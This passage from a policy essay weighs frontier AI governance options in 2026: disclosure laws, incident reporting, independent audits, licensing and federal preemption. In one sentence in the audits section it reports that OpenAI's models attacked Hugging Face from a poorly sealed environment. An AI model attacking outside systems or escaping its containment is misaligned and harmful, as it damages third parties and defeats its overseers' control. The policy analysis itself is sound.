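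*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026, credits California's law with inspiring similar rules in New York and Illinois. It calls the law a critical first step but describes several basic choices the state still has to make, including how detailed a company's safety framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It recommends that the state build its testing capacity and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. None of this shows that the law has prevented harm, which would be difficult to show after less than a year.

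*Trust but Verify* is well informed about the law but not detached from it. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead author of the California report that first proposed the approach. One member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.

The EU AI Act shows how a reporting duty can fail. Its duty to report serious incidents depends on one uncertain definition, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal to the EU's AI Office. LawAI thinks the uncertain definition may be partly responsible, and recommends a broader reading of the law and better incentives to report voluntarily. Officials could correct the definition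 fairly easily, but until they do, a low number of reports will not show that few incidents have occurred.

A company can report its precautions honestly even if they are inadequate. This is the main criticism from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stricter rules. According to ARI, no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks, and each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own commitments in the past two years. A company could set a very high threshold for danger, publish it and fully comply with a pure disclosure law.

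When a company publishes its standards, outsiders can notice changes to them, as they did when Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. Customers, journalists and legislators can then object, though the company may ignore them.

### Independent audits

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommended reporting of harmful events and third-party audits under government oversight. It argued that these would let a government learn about risks and verify companies' claims without greatly expanding its own staff. It also raised the concern that a single AI regulator's powers could overlap with those of many existing agencies.

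The audits that Illinois requires are fairly straightforward because they check a company against its own safety policies. But an auditor who checked Anthropic this way would use the reworded CB-2 threshold, even if the earlier wording was safer.

Auditing whether the policy itself is good enough would be much more useful, but also much harder. The auditor would need an outside standard for "dangerous capabilities", and Stanford HAI cautions that such terms are open to interpretation and sometimes technically infeasible to apply. Anderljung and colleagues say auditors also need expertise and enough time and access to the model, because a shallow audit can give false assurance. An auditor paid by the developer would also have a reason to be lenient, although paying auditors from a common fund could reduce this problem.

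ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let private auditors gradually take over the work, but only with government approval, and the government would always keep the power to act if the auditors failed. That seems sensible, since an auditor can report a danger but cannot order a company to deal with it.

The evidence supports outside checks of this second kind. OpenAI took several days to work out that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so even a well-staffed developer can misjudge how well it is containing its models. Auditors could find that a model's test environment was badly sealed without knowing exactly how dangerous the model was.

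### When a licence would be justified

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes Sam Altman's call for Congress to create an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice backed a tiered federal scheme similar to one from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. The Brookings article argues that a licence would not be enough by itself, particularly if it covered only the most capable systems.

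Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious. They wanted evidence of possible large-scale harm, signs that milder rules would not be enough, reliable tests, standards that experts updated regularly, and regulators with enough technical knowledge to challenge the companies. A licence to release a model would depend on meeting safety standards. A licence to develop one might require strong security and a risk assessment before training, with subsidies to help smaller organisations comply.

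They worried about concentrated power, industry influence, and the risk that a corrupt or authoritarian government could abuse its control over the licensed companies. To keep companies from capturing the regulator, they suggested consulting a wide range of groups, rotating officials between roles, and making them wait before taking jobs in the industry. These measures would help against capture but would not stop a government that wanted to misuse its power.

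Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) had rejected licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a month before the other 2023 paper appeared. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so enforcing it would mean monitoring data centres, and that this monitoring would have to become more intrusive as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, had cost less than $1 million to train, using 384 chips for 60 days.

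Falcon showed that capable models were becoming cheap, but not that people could cheaply train one that Anderljung and colleagues' proposal would cover. Even if the chips had run at their full rated speed, its training would have taken only about 6.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a 160th of the 10^26 they suggested as a threshold.

The fall in the compute needed for a given capability is a better argument against licensing. A 44-fold fall in seven years means a tenfold fall in a little over four, and the compute needed for language models has probably fallen faster. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that licensing would delay wide access to a given capability by a few years at most, after which too many people could afford it. They mean this as a criticism, but a few years would be very valuable to anyone trying to repair old hospital equipment. Open-weight developers abroad might shorten the delay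 to months, which is a stronger objection to licensing in one country.

They also feared market concentration. If many employers use one company's model, for example, those employers may all reject the same job applicant. This objection and the first one could both hold if honest small firms obeyed the rule and malicious or foreign ones ignored it. Otherwise the two seem to conflict, since a licence that nobody could enforce would not keep competitors out.

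In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine a kind of licence modelled on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. The FDA makes companies test a drug and can then refuse to let them sell it. These two powers reinforce each other because a company that needs approval has a strong reason to test in the way the regulator wants, and to keep a good reputation for when it seeks approval for its next drug.

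Four features make this work for medicines, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI has them to the same degree:

- **A fixed product.** A drug is a particular molecule. Developers and users keep changing a model and the software around it, so it is unclear when the result needs new approval or whether old test results still apply.
- **Known dangers.** Doctors know to look for liver damage and how to measure it. Nobody has comparable indicators of catastrophic risk from AI.
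- **Visible testing.** The FDA can see which trials a company is running. AI developers can keep many of their tests private.
- **Control over unapproved products.** A drug that fails its trials can usually sit harmlessly on a shelf. Someone can steal a model that the regulator has refused to approve, and a laboratory in another country can build a similar one.

The most important difference is in how regulators can measure danger. If none of 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver damage, a regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate in similar patients is below about 1 in 1,000. Regulators cannot run a comparable trial to find out how often terrorists using a model would cause a pandemic. They have to infer the danger from laboratory exercises, simulated attacks and expert opinion, which are weaker grounds for keeping a product off the market.

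Enforcement is difficult even in established industries. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies but had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments five years later. US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI developers face far less supervision than that.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. The FDA's system took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let officials inspect medicines and remove them after they went on sale, but the government did not review new drugs before sale until the 1930s, or require proof that they worked until 1962. Lighter AI rules could help regulators learn in a similar way. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that drug regulation advanced partly in response to crises, and that a country might not recover from the worst kind of AI disaster.

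A US licence would also face legal challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that constitutional protection of free speech might cover some algorithms or outputs but would not rule out regulation. The government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because due process protects such interests. Careful drafting could probably deal with this.

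The conditions that Anderljung and colleagues set are only partly met at the end of 2026. OpenAI's finding that its models have Critical cyber capabilities is evidence of possible large-scale harm. But California's disclosure law has been in force for only about a year and New York's begins in January 2027, so it is too early to conclude that milder approaches have failed. Tests for biological danger are also too uncertain to use routinely in deciding which models may go on sale. A general licence therefore looks premature, but a power to stop a particular model on specific evidence is easier to defend. The US government has already used export controls in this way against Claude Fable 5. A law could at least require the government to give reasons and let the developer appeal.

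Congress may decide how strict the duties should be before the states have learned much from their own. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories for testing different approaches. One federal rule would be simpler for developers, but if it required only disclosure and overrode everything stricter, Illinois could not find out whether its audits work.
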